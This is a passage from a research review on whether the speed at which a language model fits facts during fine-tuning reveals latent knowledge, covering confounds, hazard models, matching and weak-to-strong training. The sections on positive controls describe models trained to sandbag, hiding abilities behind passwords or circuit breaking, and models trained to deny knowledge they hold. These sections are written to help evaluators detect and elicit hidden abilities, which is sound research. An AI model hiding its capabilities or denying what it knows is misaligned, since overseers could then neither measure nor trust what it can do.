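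*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also corrected a finding from BLUR, a benchmark for unlearning, that texts on a topic closer to the forgotten material restored more of it. BLUR measured recovery after one epoch on sets of different sizes, so the larger sets received more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers stopped. When the later study gave every set the same number of steps and took the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much of the forgotten material as passages about Harry Potter.

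Unequal numbers of updates may also explain a discrepancy between two studies of fact learning. *From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) reported minimal gains from training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 200 terms and codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of signs and symptoms. When Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the same model on 800 HPO terms, it learned 71.9% of them. Both studies used the same learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and number of phrasings per term (five), but the larger set meant 2,500 updates instead of about 625. The terms also differed, so the number of updates may not fully explain the discrepancy.

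### Starting loss

A lower starting loss gives an example a head start even if training changes its answer no more easily than any other. Let $p$ be the probability of the labelled answer and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. Suppose that training raises $z$ at a rate of $1-p$, the gap that drives updates under cross-entropy. The time needed to go from $z_0$ to $z_1$ is then

$$t = (z_1 - z_0) + (e^{z_1} - e^{z_0})$$

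An answer that starts at a probability of 1 in 3,000 takes 9.0 units of time to reach 50%, while one that starts at 5% takes 3.9. The difference in starting point alone makes the second 2.3 times as fast.

That head start may well reflect prior knowledge, but researchers could have found that knowledge by reading the model's output probabilities, without any training. To show that training speed reveals knowledge that prompting does not, they need the two groups to start from the same loss. Any remaining speed difference then has to come from how easily training changes the answers.

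Researchers should match individual facts on starting loss, measured over the whole answer, because two groups with the same average can still be fitted at different speeds. For example, every fact in one group might start at 6 bits, while half the facts in the other start at 1 bit and half at 11. Both groups average 6 bits, but the model will fit the 1-bit facts almost at once.

A drawback of matching on starting loss is that it removes any prior knowledge that shows up as a higher probability of the right answer. Many of the WeaklyKnown facts in Gekhman and colleagues' data would probably lose some of their speed advantage. If no speed difference remains after matching, the model may still know the facts, but how fast it fits them adds no evidence beyond its starting probabilities.

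### Regression on 800 medical terms

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used regression instead of matching. They chose 800 HPO terms, both common and rare, and trained small added matrices in the model for 20 epochs. Before training, the model gave the right code for 22 terms. Terms with latent knowledge took 2.9 epochs to learn on average and the rest took 11.4, without adjusting for other variables. By epoch 20, the model had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. Among terms with latent knowledge, those whose code appeared in at least 10% of the random samples took 1.0 epoch on average, and the others took 3.4.

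To adjust for popularity, they fitted a Cox proportional hazards model:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3 + \beta_4 x_4}$$

The hazard $h$ is the rate at which the model learns terms it has not yet learned at epoch $t$, and $h_0$ is that rate when all four variables are zero. Raising a variable by one unit multiplies the hazard by $e^{\beta}$, the hazard ratio.

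| Variable | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge (yes or no) | 2.72 | 1.98–3.73 |
| Number of disease annotations that use the term | 2.42 | 2.06–2.85 |
| Frequency of the code in medical papers | 1.44 | 1.08–1.93 |
| Frequency of the term in medical papers | 0.96 | 0.89–1.04 |

The two highest ratios are for changes of different sizes, but Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor because its ratio is the highest. Latent knowledge is binary, so its ratio of 2.72 compares terms that have it with terms that don't. The annotation count is log-transformed and then standardised, so its ratio of 2.42 is the effect of one standard deviation.

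Going from 0 to 1 on an evenly split binary variable is a change of two standard deviations, so Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, recommends using the same change for numerical variables. A change of two standard deviations in annotation count would give a ratio of $2.42^2$, or 5.9, more than twice the ratio for latent knowledge.

Even this comparison is rough, because the reported averages imply that latent knowledge was far from evenly split, with only about 7% of the terms having it. Two standard deviations of such a rare variable cover about half the distance from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.7. Gelman discusses this problem with rare categories and doesn't claim that any automatic scaling solves it. The data support the conclusion that both variables predict speed, but not a ranking of the two.

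### Hazard ratios that change during training

The Cox model assumes that each hazard ratio stays the same throughout training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested this assumption and found that it did not hold, so they advise reading their ratios as averages over the 20 epochs. The learning curves also suggest that the assumption fails. Terms with latent knowledge were learned fastest at epoch 2, at 21.1% per epoch, and their learning had stopped by epoch 10. The other terms were learned fastest at epoch 4, at 9.7% per epoch, and were still being learned at epoch 20.

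The ratio can change even if knowledge always has the same effect on each fact. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates this with invented cancer trials, and the same arithmetic works for facts. Suppose half the facts in each group are easy and half are hard, and knowledge doubles the chance of learning any fact in a given epoch, from 40% to 80% for easy facts and from 10% to 20% for hard ones.

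| Epoch | Known facts learned, as a share of those left | Unknown facts learned, as a share of those left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 32% | 22% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 24% | 19% | 1.2 |

The ratio falls because the language model soon learns most of the easy known facts, leaving mostly hard ones, while many easy unknown facts remain. An average ratio therefore depends on how long training lasts. Adding a variable for difficulty would bring the ratio back to 2 in every epoch, even though both groups started with the same share of easy facts. So when a researcher adds starting loss to a hazard model, the change in the hazard ratio doesn't measure how much of the speed difference starting loss explains.

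Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing survival curves, which for facts means comparing the share learned by a given epoch. By that measure, the unadjusted gap between terms with and without latent knowledge was 28.7 percentage points at epoch 20.

### Surface variables missing from the regression

The design controlled for three of the four variables in this section. All HPO codes have the same form, such as HP:0001251, so answer length hardly varied. Each term had its own code, and every term appeared in the same number of paraphrased prompts. But the regression did not include starting loss, a serious omission because the test for latent knowledge was itself a rough measure of starting loss.

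Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi drew their 50 samples at a temperature of 1, at which a model produces each answer as often as its probabilities indicate. The chance of seeing the right code at least once is then $1 - (1-p)^{50}$:

| Probability of the right code | Starting loss | Chance of counting as latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 99.5% |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 39.5% |
| 0.5% | 7.6 bits | 22.2% |
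| 0.1% | 10.0 bits | 4.9% |

Finding that latent knowledge predicts training speed is therefore close to finding that a low starting loss predicts it. Models also learn terms with more correct samples faster, which fits this reading. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that training speed reveals anything beyond the starting probabilities.

The regression also left out the length and wording of the terms and how similar each code was to the others. The codes for ataxia and seizure, HP:0001251 and HP:0001250, differ only in the last digit. If a model has learned that many codes begin with HP:00012, it has only two digits left to guess. A random guess has a 1% chance of being right in each sample, so about 40% of such terms would count as latent knowledge even if the model knew nothing else about them.

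A second experiment used the Gene Ontology (GO), which catalogues what genes do and where in the cell they act. After training on 400 GO terms, the model gave the right codes for 22 of 379 untrained terms that it had previously got wrong. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 13.67, with a wide confidence interval of 4.39 to 42.59. Starting loss could explain this result too, since a small general shift is enough to make a code the model's first choice if it was already close.

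Comparisons of ordinary facts also need to match examples on how closely the answer resembles the question, which would have made little difference for HPO. Pericharla and colleagues compared HPO and GO codes, which are arbitrary, with gene symbols such as TP53, which resemble the name of the protein (tumor protein p53). Fine-tuning improved accuracy on held-out terms only for the gene symbols, by 13.9%. They measured resemblance by averaging the model's internal representations over the tokens of each name and each symbol, then comparing the two averages. Researchers could match question-answer pairs on the same measure, although a model's representations may also reflect what it knows about the pair.

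### Covariates measured with error

Adding a variable to a regression removes its influence only if the variable is measured well. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40 (meaning that 40% of the variation in the ratings reflected real temperature), left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions with these ratings, the false association was statistically significant 92% of the time.

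Larger samples make this worse, because they make it easier to detect the part of the confounding that remains. These are some of the false-positive rates that Westfall and Yarkoni calculated for a test that should be wrong 5% of the time:

| Sample size | Correlations with the confounder | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4 | 9% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

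Datasets of facts often contain thousands of questions, so a small p-value after adjustment is weak evidence of prior knowledge. Starting loss is probably the least reliable of the four variables, because it can change a lot with the prompt's wording. Token counts and answer frequencies are exact, but they are imperfect measures of how hard an answer is to produce.

The same problem can make an effect of knowledge look like an effect of popularity. With 50 samples, a code with a probability of 0.5% counts as unknown 78% of the time. If such codes are more common among heavily annotated terms, the annotation count will pick up some of the effect of knowledge that the sampling test missed, and this could explain part of the annotation count's hazard ratio of 2.42.

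Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error together with the effects. A simpler improvement is to average the starting loss over several wordings of each question.

### Regression to the mean

Measurement error also affects matching, especially when the two groups come from different populations. Suppose real facts that a model may know have an average starting loss of 4 bits, and invented facts have an average of 8. A researcher measures each loss with one prompt, at a reliability of 0.6, and matches facts from the two groups at 6 bits. Real facts at 6 bits look unusually hard for their group, partly because the prompt happened to suit them badly. Invented facts at 6 bits look unusually easy, partly because the prompt happened to suit them well. With other prompts, both will tend to move back towards their own averages:

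$$4 + 0.6 \times (6 - 4) = 5.2 \text{ bits}, \qquad 8 + 0.6 \times (6 - 8) = 6.8 \text{ bits}$$

The groups seem equal in starting loss but differ by 1.6 bits. The model would then fit the real facts faster because their starting loss is lower, and the researcher might conclude that the model had hidden knowledge of them. Averaging over five prompts would raise the reliability of the measurement to about 0.88 and reduce the difference to about 0.5 bits. Measuring the loss again with new prompts after matching would show whether a difference remains.

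Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, simulated this problem for policy studies that compare how an outcome changes in a treated place and in similar untreated ones. The simulated policy had no effect. When the treated place started three standard deviations above the average of the others, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a 25% rate after matching on earlier outcomes and a 5% rate without matching. They proposed subtracting the expected regression to the mean, which restored the 5% rate for normally distributed errors but not always for errors with more extreme values.

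Statisticians disagree about whether to match on earlier outcomes in difference-in-differences studies. *Constructing a More Closely Matched Control Group in a Difference-in-Differences Analysis* advises against it, after finding more bias with such matching than without it. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) describes a trade-off, because matching on earlier outcomes also makes the groups more alike in unmeasured ways. It can therefore reduce bias if the measurements are reliable enough, and using several of them helps.

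Starting loss directly affects fitting speed, so when testing for latent knowledge, it is better to measure starting loss well and choose groups in which it is already similar.

### Popularity

Matching on popularity can remove the differences in prior knowledge that researchers want to study. Pericharla and colleagues used popularity as a stand-in for how likely a term and its code were to have appeared together in a model's pretraining data. Two equally popular facts probably appeared about equally often in that data, so the model may have learned both or neither. If it seems to have learned only one, the difference may come from lucky guesses or errors in the popularity measure.

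The effect of matching on popularity depends on how popularity is measured. HPO terms such as "tremor" are common in medical papers, but their codes are rare. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's regression, the frequency of the code made a significant difference to speed, but the frequency of the term did not. Matching on how often a name occurs would remove the advantage of a familiar name but leave most of the variation in exposure to the fact. Matching on how often the name and the answer occur together would also remove much of that variation.

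Annotation counts could reflect familiarity with either the term or its code, and the hazard ratio doesn't show which.

### Too few comparable facts

Matching works only where the two groups overlap. *Assessing the impact of natural policy experiments on socioeconomic inequalities in health* makes this point about propensity score matching, which pairs people who were about equally likely to be affected by a policy. The result is an average over the kinds of people found in both groups. Similarly, facts that a model recites under every prompt have a starting loss near zero. Few invented facts will match them, so a matched comparison would leave out most of the recited facts.

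Overlap also shrinks as researchers match on more variables. With 12 templates, three bands of answer length, four of answer frequency and five of starting loss, there are 720 combinations. A training set of 6,142 examples, the size that Gekhman and colleagues used, would average 8.5 examples per combination. The examples would not be spread evenly, so many combinations would contain only known facts, only unknown facts or none at all.

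Wider bands keep more examples but allow larger differences within each match, which regression can then adjust for. *Statistical matching for conservation science* reports that combining matching with another statistical method tends to give more accurate and robust estimates than using either alone. Matching also leaves the regression less to correct, so a wrong assumption about the shape of an effect, such as treating the effect of answer length as linear, should distort the estimate less.

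## From a remaining speed difference to a claim about latent knowledge

Each control removes some explanations of a faster fit, leaves others and usually adds a new one:

| Control | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled within a template | Template, answer frequency, average answer length, familiarity of names | Cues in the wording, related facts | Conflict with stored answers |
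| Answers drawn at random from a list | Differences between the questions themselves | Cues in the wording, related facts | Conflict with stored answers, changed answer frequencies |
| Invented facts about invented entities | Doubt about whether the baseline facts are new to the model | Familiarity of the entity | Unfamiliar names, patterns in generated answers |
| Post-cutoff facts | Most differences in the familiarity of the entity | Guessable answers, leaked facts | Changes in topic and vocabulary |
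| Two models crossed over two sets | Any ease that both models share | Skill at using cues, related facts | Chance differences between runs |
| Matching or regression | The measured variables | Unmeasured variables, measurement error | Regression to the mean, loss of knowledge that shows in the starting loss |

One control can sometimes account for something another misses, but none fully rules out the influence of related facts, which are other things the model knows about an entity that make the answer easier to guess.

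### The premises of the inference

Suppose a speed difference remains after a researcher has combined several controls. The argument from that difference to prior knowledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two sets of examples differ only in whether the model had prior knowledge of the answers.
2. Prior knowledge makes a model fit an example sooner.
3. Nothing else in the model speeds up one set more than the other.
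4. Therefore, the model held the facts in the faster set before fine-tuning.

To call this knowledge latent, the researcher also has to show that ordinary prompting doesn't bring it out.

Only random assignment makes the first premise true on average, so two sets of real facts will also differ in other ways. A reference model that predates all the facts can help show whether those differences are big enough to explain the speed gap.

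Results from Dang and colleagues' invented biographies and Lee and colleagues' formerly bilingual model are good evidence that prior knowledge can speed up fitting. There are exceptions, such as knowledge that earlier training has suppressed, but they mostly lead researchers to miss facts a model holds rather than credit it with facts it doesn't.

The hardest premise to defend is that nothing in the model besides knowledge of the facts in question makes one set faster to fit. Most controls deal with the training examples, but a pretrained model contains much more than those facts.

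Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the set as a whole. Suppose one set takes 9 epochs on average and the other takes 11. The model might have a slight advantage on every fact in the faster set, or it might fit a quarter of them in 3 epochs and the rest in 11. The distribution of fitting times can help distinguish these cases, although a fast cluster could also consist of examples that are simply easier to fit.

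### Explanations that survive the controls

New facts about equally familiar entities are the best control for the advantage of a familiar name, but popularity is an imperfect measure of familiarity. A model may have read a thousand match reports that name a footballer and only one biography of a poet, and it may learn a new birthplace more easily for one than for the other.

Related facts are harder to control for. A model might have learned that a painter studied in Turku and wrote her letters in Finnish, but not where she was born. It could then fit "Turku" as her birthplace faster than it would for someone it had learned nothing about. The gap between true and shuffled answers would include this advantage. Comparing with invented people would not remove it, because they have no such background, and comparing with a reference model might not either, because that model may not have learned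 the related facts.

To measure the contribution of related facts, researchers could collect the model's output about the painter, delete any direct statement of her birthplace, and give the rest to a second model that has no information about her. If this lowers the second model's loss on the right answer from 6 bits to 3.5, the related facts contribute about 2.5 bits. Researchers could also choose facts that almost nothing else implies, such as the day of the month on which someone was born.

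A model can also have an association that falls short of knowledge. If a singer's name often appeared near the word "London" in the pretraining text, the model may fit "London" quickly as her birthplace without having stored where she was born. Training a second copy of the model to answer that she went to school in London would help test this. If the copy fits that answer just as quickly, the model probably associates her name with the city without any particular relation between them.

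How strong an association must be to count as knowledge is partly a matter of definition. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose drawing the line at what a model can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling and search. They call training elicitation when it makes those outputs more likely and creation when it extends the range of outputs. They argue that a gain in performance alone doesn't show which has happened. Where the line falls also depends on the budget. A model that gives the right birthplace a probability of 0.1% has a 5% chance of producing it in 50 samples and a 99% chance in 5,000. Anyone claiming that a model "held" such a fact therefore needs to state the number of samples.

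### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A model may fit an example quickly because it has already learned to answer that form of question. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated this ability from knowledge of the facts. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 1,000 fictional countries and their capitals. They gave one copy each fact only as a statement ("The capital of A is B"), and gave the other the same facts in five forms, including a question and a command. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

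The researchers tested 300 of the new facts and averaged the results over eight pairs of runs:

| Form of the request | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Neither copy had seen the last three forms in training. The copies had learned the new facts about equally well, since their accuracy and loss on the original statements were nearly the same. Training the first copy four times as long on the statements did not help it with the list form in the third row.

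The ability to retrieve facts carried over between subjects. When the earlier examples were about currencies instead of capitals, accuracy on the two forms in the middle rows averaged 94.4%. The average was still 68.1% when every earlier country was paired with the wrong capital. A retrieval route can therefore help produce answers without containing any information about them.

Jang and colleagues measured retrieval after training, not how fast a model fits questions, but their results suggest that a model would fit new facts sooner in a question form it already knows how to answer, because it would only have to learn the facts. Using the same form in both sets should remove most of this advantage, particularly since the route worked for facts that played no part in creating it. Some of the advantage could remain if pretraining presented the two sets differently, with footballers in lists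 and poets in full sentences, for example. Comparing two models needs more care, because only one of them may have a route for the chosen form. The crossed design cancels that advantage if both sets use the same form.

### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that pretraining helps a model fit a group of examples faster. To support it, researchers need to show that the group's speed advantage is larger in the pretrained model than in the same network with random weights or much less pretraining. The benefit could come from a better command of language, familiar names or skill at using cues, so it is little evidence that the model already knew the facts in the examples.

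A stronger claim is that the model already held information about these particular answers. This claim requires the model to fit the true answers faster than answers shuffled among questions with the same cues, and faster than new answers about equally familiar entities. A reference model that lacks the information should also show no speed advantage on the known set.

A researcher can also test for latent knowledge by dividing the suspected facts at random, training the model on half and testing it on the other half. Training on one person's birthplace can't teach the model another's, so correct answers on the held-out half must come from prior knowledge, guessing or patterns in the answers. Post-cutoff facts help to estimate how much the last two contribute. Suppose accuracy on 500 held-out suspected facts rises from 3% to 17%, and accuracy on 500 held-out post-cutoff facts with the same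 template rises from 3% to 7%. The gain on the suspected facts is 10 percentage points larger, so the model probably held information about roughly 50 of them.

Held-out gains may still miss most of what a model has stored. Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions, including any lucky guesses. Jang and colleagues found a large effect from including requests as well as statements in training. When 5% of the new capitals also appeared in other request forms, the model answered 38.1% of list-form requests about capitals it had read only as statements. It answered 0.3% when the same share of facts was reworded as other statements instead.

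The strongest claim is that the model knew one particular fact. The evidence for it depends as much on the share of facts that are latent as on the speed difference. Suppose a model can't state any of 1,000 facts when prompted but has stored 100 of them. Within three epochs, it fits 80 of those 100 and 135 (15%) of the other 900. Only 80 of the 215 quickly fitted facts, or 37%, were stored. Suppose the researcher instead leaves each fact out of training in turn and then prompts the model for it. If the model produces 40 of the stored answers and correctly guesses 9 (1%) of the others, 40 of its 49 correct answers, or 82%, come from storage. This test misses the other 60 stored facts.

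To make a claim about a single fact, a researcher should leave that fact out of training, repeat the run with different random seeds, and check that the model prefers the right answer to plausible alternatives. A model without the fact should fail the same test.

Paraphrases are useful mainly when the model has not trained on the fact. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports how often a model that gets a question wrong in its original wording gets at least one paraphrase right. It treats the best result over all wordings as a measure of latent knowledge. If a paraphrase brings out the answer, researchers don't need to infer the knowledge from training speed. But each extra paraphrase gives the model another chance to guess right. If guesses were independent and each had a 5% chance of being right, the model would get at least one of ten wordings right about 40% of the time. Requiring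 correct answers on most wordings, or comparing the success rate with the rate for facts the model doesn't know, reduces this problem.

If a model can answer a paraphrase after training on a fact, this may only mean that training made the fact usable in other forms. The copy of Pythia trained on many request forms could answer most list-form requests about capitals that were entirely new to it. Researchers would need to show that facts the model is suspected of already knowing transfer to paraphrases better than invented facts do after the same training.

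### Why a slow fit doesn't show absence

A model can hold a fact and still be slow to give it as an answer. It may lack a way to retrieve the fact when asked, or earlier training may have taught it to refuse or to answer wrongly. The copy of Pythia trained only on statements never gave the right capital in the list form. When Jang and colleagues added a single fixed direction to its internal state just before the answer, without changing its weights, accuracy rose from 0% to 92.1%. The direction could not have supplied the answers, because they had built it from prompts that didn't mention capitals.

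Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out abilities that researchers know are present. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) used Mistral models that other training had taught to hide an ability. Some were password-locked, meaning that they performed well only when the prompt contained a password. Others were circuit-broken, which is a way of hiding an ability by disrupting the model's internal representations. The paper compared putting five solved examples in the prompt with updating all the model's parameters:

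| | Accuracy with five examples in the prompt | Accuracy after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base model | 57.8% | 28.2% |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned model | 51.4% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base model | 26.8% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned model | 28.1% | 29.4% |

The fine-tuning figures are averages of five runs, and the runs behind the first figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Even so, a researcher who used only fine-tuning would have badly underestimated both password-locked models, and one who used only prompting would have underestimated the circuit-broken base model.

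A slow fit is stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge if the same procedure has passed a positive control, meaning that it reliably detects knowledge researchers have hidden in a similar model.

### Positive controls

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built many of the models used for this purpose. They trained a strong model to answer as well as it could when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned it on good answers to prompts without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

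On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the model needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution contains more information than a choice between options and is harder to memorise. Answers to factual questions are also short, so the MMLU result is probably the better guide to how many examples it would take to bring out latent facts.

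The training also restored abilities that the examples didn't cover. When the researchers locked one model on both coding and mathematics, training on examples from one subject helped unlock the other, usually even when the two had different passwords. As with held-out facts, the examples can't have taught the model the subject they didn't cover, so the model must already have had that ability.

In a sanity check, fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's own answers slightly raised its accuracy on two of the four main tasks. Some improvement can therefore occur even when the labels contain no better answers than the model already gives.

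Hidden abilities that researchers create by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to restore. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions. They locked some functions behind a password, either from the start of training or after the network had learned all the functions. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. They also note that when a model naturally fails to show an ability, the failure may depend on context in more complicated ways than a password lock does, and the ability may be less prominent in the model.

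*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced the circuit-broken models as a harder test. For writing code, only fine-tuning brought out the abilities hidden in these models, and the paper recommends fine-tuning where possible. The later results with Mistral suggest running several methods, because the best one depends on how the ability was hidden.

All these models have hidden skills. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying latent facts in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to hold specific pieces of knowledge, which the models used in other tasks but denied having when asked.

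A positive control for fitting speed could combine this idea with invented biographies. Researchers would continue a model's pretraining on text about invented people, then train it to deny knowing some of the birthplaces. They would train a second copy to make the same denials without having read the birthplaces. They would then train both copies on the birthplace questions. If the first copy fits the answers faster, the method can detect hidden facts of this kind.

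The number of times the model is trained on each birthplace should vary. The first copy might be 6 epochs faster on facts seen 100 times but only half an epoch faster on facts seen five times, a difference within the variation between runs. Finding no speed difference for real facts would then be evidence only against the model having learned them through many repetitions. It could still have learned thousands of facts that appeared only a few times in its training data.

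### Measuring elicitation in bits and parameters

*Bits That Count* studies the distinction using EDL, the information from training that helps a model predict new examples. It finds that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less of this information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. This held across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

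The evidence that prior knowledge causes this pattern comes from a controlled experiment. Donoway and colleagues describe first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measuring how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier teaching cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. It also made EDL per token fall throughout as the training set grew, rather than rising at first as it did without the skill.

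This strongly supports the premise that prior knowledge speeds up learning, because surface ease can't explain a change on the same task. It doesn't show which part of the earlier training helped, since a model that has practised multiplication may also have become better at handling digits in general. Giving another copy the same amount of practice at a different kind of arithmetic would help separate knowledge of multiplication from general skill with digits.

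The result does not transfer directly to isolated facts, where EDL can be low whether or not the model already knows them. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 birthplace questions with 64 equally common answers. If it has stored the facts but needs to learn how to retrieve them, its loss on new questions might fall steadily from 6 bits to 2 over the first 50 examples. The average excess over those examples is 2 bits, so EDL is about 100 bits. If the model doesn't know any of the birthplaces, its loss on new questions stays at 6 bits and EDL is about zero. EDL is small in both cases, but the loss on held-out facts falls by 4 bits only if the model has stored them.

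Limiting the number of trainable parameters is another way to prevent a model from learning the answers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of what fine-tuning adds, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Recovery followed a logistic curve as the number of parameters increased, across task formats, model sizes and model families.

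A hundred trained parameters of 32 bits each can store at most 3,200 bits, and in practice would store far less. Memorising 1,000 birthplaces with 64 equally likely answers takes 6,000 bits, so these parameters alone could not hold them all. If the model still fitted nearly all the questions, much of the information must have come from the pretrained weights or from cues in the questions. Running the same test on invented facts with similar cues would show how much the cues contribute.

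A tight limit on trainable parameters can also hide knowledge if each fact needs its own adjustment to bring it out. Donoway and colleagues report that training a limited set of parameters falls behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per parameter for existing abilities, and above 1 bit for new ones. These thresholds are for skills and may differ for facts.

### Weak-to-strong training

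The same choice between knowledge and ease as explanations arises when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by smaller models, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong student usually became more accurate than its supervisor, and one hope was that it was drawing on what it already knew instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes.

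When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. It seemed to learn from the correct labels first and from the supervisor's errors later. We would expect this if the student already knew the right answers. But correct labels may follow a simpler or more consistent pattern than errors, and there are usually more of them, so a student could fit them sooner without knowing anything about the subject.

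Burns and colleagues tested the effect of the error pattern by changing which labels were wrong while keeping their share the same. The student learned errors on the longest questions much faster than a weak model's natural errors. When the errors were random, it often didn't learn them at all, and its accuracy kept improving. In another test, they added the supervisor's verdict to each question, which made the verdict trivial to copy. The student then closed only 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and that of a student trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. The students had the same prior knowledge in every condition, so these differences came from how easy the errors were to learn.

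More recent theory confirms that a student doesn't need prior knowledge to learn the correct pattern first. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses networks with random, untrained features. The student learns the parts of the true pattern at different times and picks up the teacher's random errors only later, so it outperforms the teacher if training stops in between. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find a similar sequence in a two-layer image network with plenty of data, where early training corrects the teacher's labels and further training can undo some of the benefit.

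Prior knowledge can contribute as well. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) identify three ways a student can surpass its teacher in simple models. Two depend on regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its labels. In the third, the student uses its broader pretraining to learn features that the teacher can't represent. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found in experiments with language models that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels, which is compatible with either explanation.

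To separate them, researchers need a reference student that lacks the relevant knowledge and trains on exactly the same labels. These made-up figures are the numbers of steps each student takes to fit half of each group:

| | Correct labels | Incorrect labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained student | 100 | 600 | 6 |
| Reference student | 400 | 800 | 2 |

The reference student also fits the correct labels first, so a twofold difference in speed can occur without prior knowledge. The pretrained student has a further threefold advantage, which could come from knowledge of the answers or from better general features. A reference student pretrained on similar text that omits the relevant subject would help distinguish between these explanations better than a network with random weights.

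Swapping "true" and "false" in every label is an easier but weaker test. It keeps the pattern equally simple but reverses its meaning. If a student fits the swapped labels more slowly, it must have already associated the statements with the correct labels to some extent. But a student that knows which statements are true might still fit both versions equally fast, because it could learn to reverse its answers with a small adjustment.

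The correct labels may also coincide with another feature that the student detects easily. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested ways of getting truthful judgements from a model without labels for the task. On a dataset of political claims, most methods picked up a claim's political leaning instead of its truth, even though the prompt was about truth. The study did not test weak-to-strong training, but its result is a reason to balance such features between correctly and incorrectly labelled examples. Equally accurate supervisors can also have very different effects. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that the student's own features can represent.

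Password-locked models can also serve as a positive control, because researchers know what ability they contain. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their accuracy with the password. Training on more examples did not close the gap. Training a model of similar size without the hidden ability on the same answers would show how much of the improvement over Llama 7B depended on that ability.
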